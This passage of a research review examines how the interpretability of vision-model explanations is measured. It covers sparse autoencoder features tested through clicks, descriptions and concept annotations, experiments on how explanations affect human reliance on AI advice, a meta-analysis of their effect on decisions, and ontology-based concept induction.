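| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points |

Another reasonable correction is to divide each model's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible. The gap between the baseline and a perfect score was 40.0 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. This gives 23.0/40.0 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The control experiment therefore shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

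### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. In both tasks, participants first see a synthetic image and nine real pictures that strongly activate the feature, each with a heatmap. In the *localizability* test, they then click where the feature should respond in a new picture. In the *semanticity* test, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

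The study compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and picked the three features that contributed most to the model's answer for each of 559 pictures. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, many more than in earlier tests.

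#### How the clicks become a score

A method called RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the effect, produces a heatmap of where the feature responds. The scoring then has three steps:

1. Read the heatmap's value at the clicked point and find p, the share of points in the picture with a value no higher than this.
2. Find the same share for the heatmap's average value. Call it m.
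3. If p is less than m, the score is 0.5 × p/m. Otherwise, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

For example, if the feature responds to one small patch of snow, the heatmap has a bright spot and is dark elsewhere. The spot raises the average, perhaps above the values at 80% of the points (m = 0.8). A click on a point brighter than 95% of the picture then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click on a point brighter than 60% of it scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. If the average were higher than the values at only half the points (m = 0.5), the same clicks would score 0.95 and 0.6.

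A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, is the score for a click at the heatmap's average value. Someone who clicked at random on the snow heatmap would score lower on average. Their clicks would land below the average value 80% of the time, for a mean score of 0.25, and above it 20% of the time, for a mean score of 0.75, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. The baseline therefore still depends on the shape of the heatmap, and features with a small bright spot are at a disadvantage.

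#### How the descriptions become a score

To score a description, a program cuts out the region around the brightest point in each of the nine example pictures. CLIP converts the description and the nine regions into lists of numbers, and the program averages the cosine similarity between the description and each region. Colin and colleagues call this "plausibility", but it measures how well the words match the pictures, not how convincing anyone finds them. The scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature score about 0.19. A different model measures agreement, or how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are.

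#### Results for the six models

The researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people who had passed their attention checks. The table gives the median for clicks, multiplied by 100, and the scores for descriptions and confidence:

| Model | Clicks | Match with pictures | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
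| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the foundation models, beat all four of them on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on the match with the pictures. The confidence ratings were close together, so DINOv2's lead means little in itself. But choosing the model whose features people felt they understood best would have meant choosing one of the worst, so the illusion of explanatory depth evidently extends to galleries of pictures.

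The best predictor of the scores was how concentrated a feature's activity was. Models whose features responded to small regions did better on clicks (correlation 0.91) and on the match with the pictures (0.99). This makes sense because when a feature responds across half a picture, the viewer has to guess which of many things it has detected. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. A model's tendency to use the same parts of a picture as people do had almost no relation to the scores; a network can respond to the right place and still represent what is there in a way that people cannot recognise.

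Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, since none of the correlations between the two was significant. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (labelling each region of a picture) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so better models may well have features that are harder to understand.

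### How far the scores depend on other software

Both tests compare people's answers only indirectly with what the feature computes. The click test depends on RISE, and the description test depends on CLIP to measure how well words fit pictures. Colin and colleagues tested both dependencies.

First, they scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from a different attribution method, called HSIC. All six scores fell:

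| Model | RISE | HSIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

They conclude that the broad order stays the same, which is only partly true. ViT-B is still first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP are still at the bottom. But ViT-S drops from second to fourth, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore seem reliable, while the advantage over DINOv3 and CLIP may come partly from the choice of heatmap.

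They also scored the descriptions with six other models that compare text and pictures, in place of CLIP. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with CLIP's at about 0.7 or more. Among the five models of similar size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, while the order of the other three was less stable. CLIP's features had the best match of any foundation model when CLIP did the scoring, but they fell well below those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 when BLIP did. A scorer might give higher scores to features from its own network, though SigLIP's features came last even when SigLIP scored them.

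The sparse autoencoders could also have affected the results. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models. The comparison between models is therefore fairly robust to this variation, but someone studying a single CLIP feature may be looking at something that another training run would not have found.

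These checks cannot reveal errors that all the heatmap methods or all the scoring models share. They also do not help determine whether a feature responds to snow or to pale ground, because people with either idea will click on the same place, and both descriptions will match pictures of snow quite well.

### Naming a feature and predicting its activity

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how active a feature would be in each part of a picture. The study tested only two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. Both came from a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2's activations for photographs of birds. Participants first saw five pictures, each divided into a grid of 16 squares, with the feature's activity in each square shown as low, medium or high. They then described the feature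 and predicted its activity in every square of ten new pictures. The correct answers were the recorded activations, so the test needed neither a heatmap method nor a model to judge descriptions.

Most people correctly named the features that respond to branches and water. Their predictions of each feature's activity were less accurate, with an average correlation with the true activity of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. So a person can name a feature correctly without knowing when it will be active. One participant could see that the water feature was related to colour and texture, but could not tell what separated medium activity from high.

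The averages cover only 16 of the original 21 people. The researchers excluded five whose descriptions were missing or very vague, and who were probably the people who understood least. Two features are also far too few for a general conclusion about sparse autoencoders. But the design is good, and could be used with pictures chosen to distinguish between similar descriptions.

### Tests of whether people recognise a concept

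Two studies of new explanation methods used easier tests. In one, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT, the network whose contributions add up exactly. They showed 38 volunteers the ten pictures that most activated each concept and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent the concept was. FaCT's concepts were rated much higher than individual channels of a similar network without the autoencoder.

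The volunteers saw each concept either with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps helped most with simple patterns from the early layers, where they raised the average rating by about 0.5. The largest increases were 3.0 points for a concept that responded to backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responded to upward curves. This is plausible because a curve can appear in pictures of almost anything, so someone looking at ten whole photographs would have no hint that the curve is what they share.

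The size of the effect is uncertain. The detailed comparison of ratings with and without heatmaps includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. Since about four people rated each version, some of those low scores were probably due to chance, and a second group would have given higher ratings on average even without heatmaps. The volunteers also never had to identify a concept, so someone who misread one could still have rated it highly.

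In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) presented HU-MCD, a method that uses a segmentation program to cut pictures into parts and then groups the parts that the network represents similarly. In their test, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted and matched that region to one of five concepts from the same class, each shown as a set of example regions. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

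| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

People recognised half of the concepts from MCD, the method that HU-MCD builds on, but matched only 31% of the regions correctly, because many concepts of the same class looked alike. Asking whether people recognise a concept is therefore not enough. If a list for "wolf" has three entries that all look like grey fur, a reader can recognise each one and still not know which of them mattered.

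HU-MCD's advantage probably comes from its segmentation program, which learned from outlines that people had drawn. Clean outlines make any region easier to recognise, whether or not the network uses it. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately by hiding concepts in order of importance, and the network's accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's concepts than with those from the other two methods. HU-MCD also found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold these frogs in photographs. Users would want to find such a fault, but the experiment did not test whether participants understood that hands could affect the network's answer.

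### Features compared with annotated concepts

If people have already labelled the concepts in a collection of pictures, researchers can compare features with those labels and need no new participants. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for labelled attributes of birds and for everyday objects. They ask how often a feature is active when a concept is present, and combine two measures into one score:

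F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pictures activating the feature that show the concept, and recall is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the feature. Suppose 60 pictures show a striped belly, and a feature is active in 40 pictures, including 30 of those 60. Its precision is 30/40 = 0.75, its recall is 30/60 = 0.5, and its F₁ score is 0.6. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did, which suggests that autoencoders often split one human concept into several parts. A reader who sees only one of these features will get an incomplete idea of the concept.

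A good match can still be a coincidence, for example if birds with striped bellies usually sit in reeds. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a solid belly with a striped one, and checked the results by hand. They then calculated

score = change for the added attribute − change for the removed attribute

where each change is the difference in the share of pictures that activate the matching features. If the edit raises the share for "striped" from 20% to 70% and lowers the share for "solid" from 60% to 30%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

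The two tests sometimes gave different results. In one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to about 2,000 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches were therefore probably coincidences. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, although the best size varied with the type of autoencoder and the pictures. Even the best features matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers trained directly on those labels.

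Unlike the tests with people, the edits allow a comparison in which only the named property changes. For the wolf classifier, this would mean removing the snow and leaving the pale ground, if an image generator can make that edit. But the method can only test concepts that somebody has labelled. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found features for a ship's mast and for the white stripe on a dog's face that had no suitable label in a standard collection, though a person might recognise either one immediately. Conversely, a feature may match the label "striped belly" almost perfectly while people who see its gallery think it responds to small brown birds.

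### Features of language models

Most of the evidence for language models comes from other language models. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's claim that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features rests on an automated procedure in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict its activity. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of neurons in language models as showing that such descriptions agree with human judgments. That is useful support, but it does not show how well people can predict a feature's activity themselves.

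People also write short labels for features, though less often than machines do, and both kinds of label can be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines features active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". In one case, the human-written label missed that the feature responded to verbs about the passage of time in the first person. In another, the machine-written label described words for physical actions and effort, which hardly fits "growing". The texts that activated this feature most suggest that it responds to verbs that go with a part of the body.

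Testing people on such features should be easier than testing them with pictures. Participants could study passages with the active words marked, then mark the words they expect to be active in a new passage. Researchers could compare these marks with the recorded activity for each word. A sentence such as "she clenched her fist" fits both labels for the second feature, so the test would also need sentences like "he pushed the cart", which describes physical effort but mentions no body part.

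## Experiments in which people decide with a model's help

A person can learn something true about a model and still make no better use of its answers. A biologist who knows that the wolf classifier relies on snow has to remember this while sorting photographs and decide each time whether to overrule the model. Some experiments measure whether explanations improve these decisions.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

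Suppose biologists identify 60% of animals correctly on their own and 75% when they see a model's answers and heatmaps. The heatmaps may have contributed nothing, because the model's answers alone could account for the improvement. A good experiment therefore has three conditions, in which people decide alone, with the model's output, and with the output plus an explanation. Only the difference between the last two conditions measures the explanation's effect.

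In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Each participant first answered alone, could change their answer after seeing the model's, and could change it again after seeing a heatmap or a text written by a language model.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
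| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer produced the whole improvement, while the explanation only made people more confident. Without the middle stage, the experiment would have seemed to show that explanations add 12 points. A weakness of this design is that people had already answered twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them less willing to change their answer.

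### Relying on the model too much or too little

An explanation should help people accept the model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. They can fail in two ways:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person accepts its answer | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects its answer | Under-reliance | Correct decision, if the person's own answer is right |

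If the model is right in a share r of cases, people's accuracy is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × c

where a is how often they accept its correct answers and c is how often they replace its wrong answers with correct ones. An explanation that makes people trust the model more will usually raise a and lower c. With a good model this improves accuracy, even if nobody has learned to recognise the model's errors.

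In an experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), reported in *Engaging with AI*, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong in 486 cases. People had been right on their own in 203 of these, and in 94 of the 203 they switched to a wrong answer. Under-reliance on the AI was at least as common as this over-reliance, which Chen and colleagues emphasise. When the AI was right and people had started with a wrong answer, they stayed wrong in 281 of 481 cases. People's accuracy rose from about 65% to 68% with the AI's suggestions, while the AI alone would have scored 77.5%.

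### Clinicians and card players with adjustable concepts

Concept bottleneck models should make errors easier to catch, because a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with clinicians and laypeople in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin showing either a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these images correctly. It listed clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each, and half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

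Only seven clinicians moved a slider, for 32 of the 120 judgements. For the other 88, clinicians agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, so they probably accepted some of its wrong answers. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original answer only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians adjust their trust to the model's accuracy, but clinicians may instead have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer.

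Using the sliders made almost no difference to accuracy (78.6% with them and 78.0% without). Clinicians who saw heatmaps scored 81.7%, against 75.0% for the rest, but the group was so small that this difference could easily be chance. Every clinician saw the concepts, so this part of the study cannot show whether the concepts helped.

The study with laypeople can, because some of them saw no explanation. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack while a model read the cards and recommended a move. The concepts described the hands, such as the sum of the player's cards. Half of the participants had a model that was 98.9% accurate. The other half had one that was only 81.3% accurate, because it had learned from aces and sevens in a different style. Furby and colleagues counted how often players chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide:

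| Model | No explanation | Concepts only | Sliders available but not used | Sliders used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 84.3% |

Without any model, players chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Seeing the concepts made them agree with the model more and play better. The improvement was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that concepts cannot make people play worse. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

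The sliders did not significantly improve accuracy. Players with the less accurate model did better when they used the sliders, while players with the accurate model did slightly worse. Players chose whether to use the sliders, so the last two columns differ in the kinds of people they include as well as in what those people did.

In Furby and colleagues' study, players matched the model's original answer about as often when they used the sliders (76.7% of the time) as when they left them alone (77.1%). Furby and colleagues report a higher rate of agreement with the sliders, 86.7%, and warn that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Their figure counts a match with any answer the model gave while the player was moving the sliders, so players had several chances to agree.

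People rarely used the controls. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 moved one, on about 60 moves in more than 700 games. When people did change a concept, the model's answer usually stayed the same. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered it. In earlier tests, these models became more accurate when a program replaced wrong concepts with the true values. In this study, people's corrections often made the concepts more accurate but usually did not improve the model's final answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relies on different concepts than people do. They recommend that developers show how the model decides, so that users do not have to work this out by experimenting.

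### Text, heatmaps and other formats compared

Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments in which each person saw only one kind of support. In both, they chose questions so that the model answered about six in ten correctly. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups that saw the model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these groups saw only the answer, and the other three also saw a heatmap, a text, or the model's probabilities for each option. The differences among the four groups were not significant.

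In the second, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Here the format mattered a great deal:

| Support | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's text | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
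| Answer and a language model's text | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's text were more accurate than the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than that of people who saw the answer alone. By the formula above, 16 of those points (0.6 × 26.7) came from accepting more correct answers and 8 (0.4 × 20) from correcting more errors. The gain therefore didn't come only from following the model more often, although people still failed to correct over half of its errors.

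The results may differ because reading an argument is a natural way to check the answer to a logic question, while readers have to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But the experiments also used different models. The texts for the puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model that sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. Each group had only 20 people, all students.

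We can also learn little about faithfulness from the LSAT result, because the text argued for an answer and people could judge that argument whether or not it described how the model had reached the answer. Even an explanation of a wrong answer can be useful in this way. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people who had misjudged radiology reports moved to the correct answer after seeing explanations of an AI's incorrect predictions.

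*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people an AI's prediction alone with adding explanations written by a language model, which varied in persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Persuasive explanations also slowed people's decisions and made their decision times less predictable, which could matter in an emergency room.

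In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications alone, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. The explanations were similar past cases, weights for each attribute, rules, or counterfactuals. None improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest, at p = 0.015, although people found them harder to understand than the weights. Choosing the format that people find clearer could therefore mean passing over the one with the strongest evidence of improving decisions.

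Chen and colleagues also compared text with visual explanations, but their paper doesn't establish which is better. In the abstract, they report that text significantly improved accuracy, but in the results section they attribute the improvement to the visual format.

Results with medical experts are mixed too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* scored 76 dermatologists by averaging their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless spots. They scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each person took part in both conditions, so practice could account for some of the difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses another dataset of expert dermatologists, in which explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone.

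### The average effect over many experiments

Single experiments disagree, so the average over many of them is a better guide. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies in which people made choices that were either right or wrong. Haag excluded tests in which people predicted the model's output, so this evidence is separate from the forward simulation experiments.

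The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If that spread were 15 percentage points, g = 0.1 would mean a difference of 1.5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Output and explanation against output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
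| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the model's answers. The explanations add very little, and in the most careful studies their effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups, found a much larger effect of 0.28.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The averages were 0.11 for attributions (the category that includes heatmaps), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag had no separate category for concepts or ontologies, so these figures can't be used to rank them against heatmaps. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task. The meta-analysis did not test this directly, but the idea is consistent with the contrast between the visual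 puzzles and the LSAT, and with Müller's finding that the mental task matters more than the heatmap method.

Averages can also hide the conditions under which explanations work. Researchers at MIT Sloan analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed these experiments and noticed that few had told participants the correct answer after each decision (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026).

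When people saw explanations but got no such feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback could plausibly help a biologist using the wolf classifier. Learning the true species after each photograph gives the biologist a much better chance of discovering that a heatmap over the snow often accompanies a mistake. But only 24 effects came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

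Most of these studies explained single predictions. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could hand each task over to an AI, and some of them first received a global explanation of how it made predictions. Those experts judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Global explanations may therefore help people decide when to use a model.

It may also be better not to show people the model's advice. *Beyond AI advice* tests combining judgements that people and the AI make independently. In 11 of 16 comparisons, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. The exceptions came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

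### How much an ideal user could gain

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because people ignored useful information in it, or because it had nothing useful to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025, *Explanations are a Means to an End*) separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal user, who knows how often each outcome follows each kind of evidence and always makes the best choice.

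One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 200 patients are ill. Half of the patients have a cloudy X-ray, and 70 of them are ill. The other 100 have a clear X-ray, and 10 of them are ill.

- Someone who knows only that 40% of patients are ill does best by skipping every biopsy, for an average score of 0.50. Giving everyone a biopsy would score 0.40.
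- An ideal user gives a biopsy to the 100 patients with cloudy X-rays, which scores (70 + 100 × 0.5)/200 = 0.60.
- Doctors with the X-ray and the model's output give a biopsy to 70 cloudy and 10 clear patients, of whom 50 are ill. They score (50 + 120 × 0.5)/200 = 0.55.
- Doctors who also see an explanation give a biopsy to 80 cloudy patients, of whom 56 are ill, and score (56 + 120 × 0.5)/200 = 0.58.

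Guo and colleagues call the difference between the ideal user and the person with no evidence, 0.10, the *theoretic value*. The doctors' own decisions already achieve half of it, which leaves a *human-complementary value* of 0.05. The *behavioural value*, the gain that people show in practice, is 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03. The remaining gap of 0.02 comes from the 20 patients with cloudy X-rays who did not get a biopsy, 14 of whom are ill. Better training or a clearer explanation could therefore still help.

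If the theoretic value had been close to zero, no explanation could have improved an ideal user's decisions, and researchers would learn little about the format from a disappointing result. Researchers can estimate this value before they recruit anyone. After a pilot in which people decide without explanations, they can also estimate how much an explanation could still improve those people's decisions.

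Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation never helps the ideal user, because a program computes it from the input and the output, which that user already has. Explanations can help only people who overlook or misuse some of this information. An explanation can make the relevant part easier to see, or help people judge whether the model is right. But someone who knows nothing about the subject has no basis for that judgement unless the explanation states something like the chance that the answer is correct.

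They applied this method to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table gives the change in accuracy when people also saw an explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap over words | +10 points |
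| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 points |
| Positive or negative reviews | Four kinds of explanation | −2 to +1 points |

In the second task, people's own decisions already contained nearly all the relevant information in the explanations. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor result before the experiment. In the first task, people were barely better than chance on their own, so they had much more to gain.

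The heatmap of randomly chosen words could not have taught anyone how the model worked, yet it helped almost as much as the real one. The highlighting may have made people more willing to follow the prediction. Bansal and colleagues had similar doubts about earlier research, in which explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the team. In such cases, people can improve simply by deferring to the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants.

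### Explanations for auditing and contesting decisions

One could object that all these experiments are wrong to judge explanations by the accuracy of people's decisions. An auditor may want to know whether a model discriminates, and a person refused a loan may want to find an error in their file. An explanation could help both without helping a loan officer decide more accurately. Haag acknowledges that accuracy leaves out other outcomes, such as long-term learning. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or a healthcare organisation to understand and do, and the answer may differ for each.

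Guo and colleagues would count an audit as a decision, since the auditor has to decide whether a model has a certain fault. Researchers who planted the fault can check the answer. In their demonstration, they trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw an explanation made up of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder and had to say which kind of model had produced a text. Three features contained nearly all the useful information but raised accuracy by only 2 points, while five raised it by 4. The auditor was a language model, so the experiment demonstrates the method but gives no evidence about people.

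The reply is convincing for auditing, and the experiments with planted faults in wolf and husky pictures already come close to such a test. Researchers could test contestability similarly by putting errors into some loan files and counting how many applicants find them and how many challenge a correct decision. Such tests need a right answer to check against. Applicants may also be owed reasons out of respect, even if the reasons lead to no further decision, and no measure of accuracy can show whether an explanation meets that obligation.

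## Explanations linked to an ontology: methods and studies

An auditor who reads "snow 0.9" still has to know that snow should not influence the answer. An ontology can store that knowledge so that software can apply it to every prediction. None of the experiments described so far tested explanations linked to an ontology, and the few studies that did are mostly small.

### A small ontology for the husky picture

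In the invented ontology below, C and D stand for classes, and C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. The only other relation is *reliedOn*, which links a prediction to whatever influenced it most.

Snow ⊑ GroundCover

GroundCover ⊑ Background

SuspectPrediction ≡ AnimalPrediction ⊓ ∃reliedOn.Background

The last line defines a suspect prediction as one that names an animal and relied on the background. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃reliedOn.Background describes anything that relied on at least one thing in the background.

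Suppose an attribution method finds that prediction 17, "wolf", relied on a patch of snow. A program called a reasoner can then derive that the patch is ground cover and therefore background, and that prediction 17 is suspect. If someone adds to the ontology that grass is a kind of ground cover (Grass ⊑ GroundCover), the reasoner will also flag predictions that relied on grass.

A flat concept list doesn't allow this, because a program treats "snow 0.9, pointed ears 0.4" as two words with numbers. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between things, such as "prediction 17 – relied on – snow patch 3". Software can search these links for every prediction that relied on snow, but it needs the ontology's definitions to conclude that snow is background. Researchers use the terms loosely. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024) treats an ontology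 as a knowledge graph together with logic rules, while other researchers use "ontology" only for the definitions.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe three roles for ontologies in explainable AI. An ontology can give developers a shared model of what explanations consist of. It can supply background knowledge for common-sense reasoning, as in the husky example. It can also help software make an explanation more general or more specific.

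### Concept induction

One use of background knowledge is to find a description of what activates a neuron. *Concept induction* starts with a set P of pictures that activate it strongly, a set N of pictures that activate it weakly, and an ontology K that includes facts about what each picture contains. The program looks for a class expression C such that

K ⊨ C(p) for every picture p in P

K ⊭ C(n) for every picture n in N

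The symbol ⊨ means "implies". So it must follow from the ontology that C describes every picture in P, and this must not follow for any picture in N. Suppose there are four pictures:

| Picture | Neuron | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Active | Wolf, snow |
| 2 | Active | Husky, ice |
| 3 | Inactive | Wolf, grass |
| 4 | Inactive | Husky, brown sand |

"Contains a wolf" fails because it misses picture 2 and includes picture 3. "Contains snow" also misses picture 2, and "contains ground cover" is too broad because it fits all four pictures. If the ontology states that snow and ice are both frozen water, the program can find ∃contains.FrozenWater, which meets the condition.

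A neuron that responds to pale ground would give the same results on these four pictures. A photograph of a white beach would reveal the difference, but the program could name the true cause only if the ontology had a class for pale surfaces and somebody had labelled them in the pictures.

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, first tried the idea on three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. They linked the labelled objects to SUMO, a general ontology with about 25,000 terms. The program returned ten descriptions of the outdoor pictures, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no floor". Six pictures are too few to decide between these descriptions. Instead of running a network, the researchers used the scene labels that came with the pictures and assumed that a trained network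 had assigned them. The experiment therefore showed only that the method can describe the difference between two sets of pictures.

In another of their tests, the program described mountain pictures as containing a body of water, because all four examples showed a river or a lake. Sarker and colleagues point out that a reader may realise from this description that the classifier could make mistakes, since a picture can show water without a mountain. The description "contains snow" would be a similar warning about the wolf classifier.

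*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to neurons in a real convolutional network and added a step to verify each proposed label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It collects new pictures of the concept from the web and confirms a label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron. It also runs a statistical test. These checks should remove many labels that matched by coincidence. But pictures of snow would also activate a neuron that responds to pale ground, so "snow" could pass the threshold and still be the wrong label.

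According to *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), the background knowledge in this work consists only of a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A program can use the hierarchy to find a more general term for "snow", but it would need definitions and other relations to infer that a prediction is suspect.

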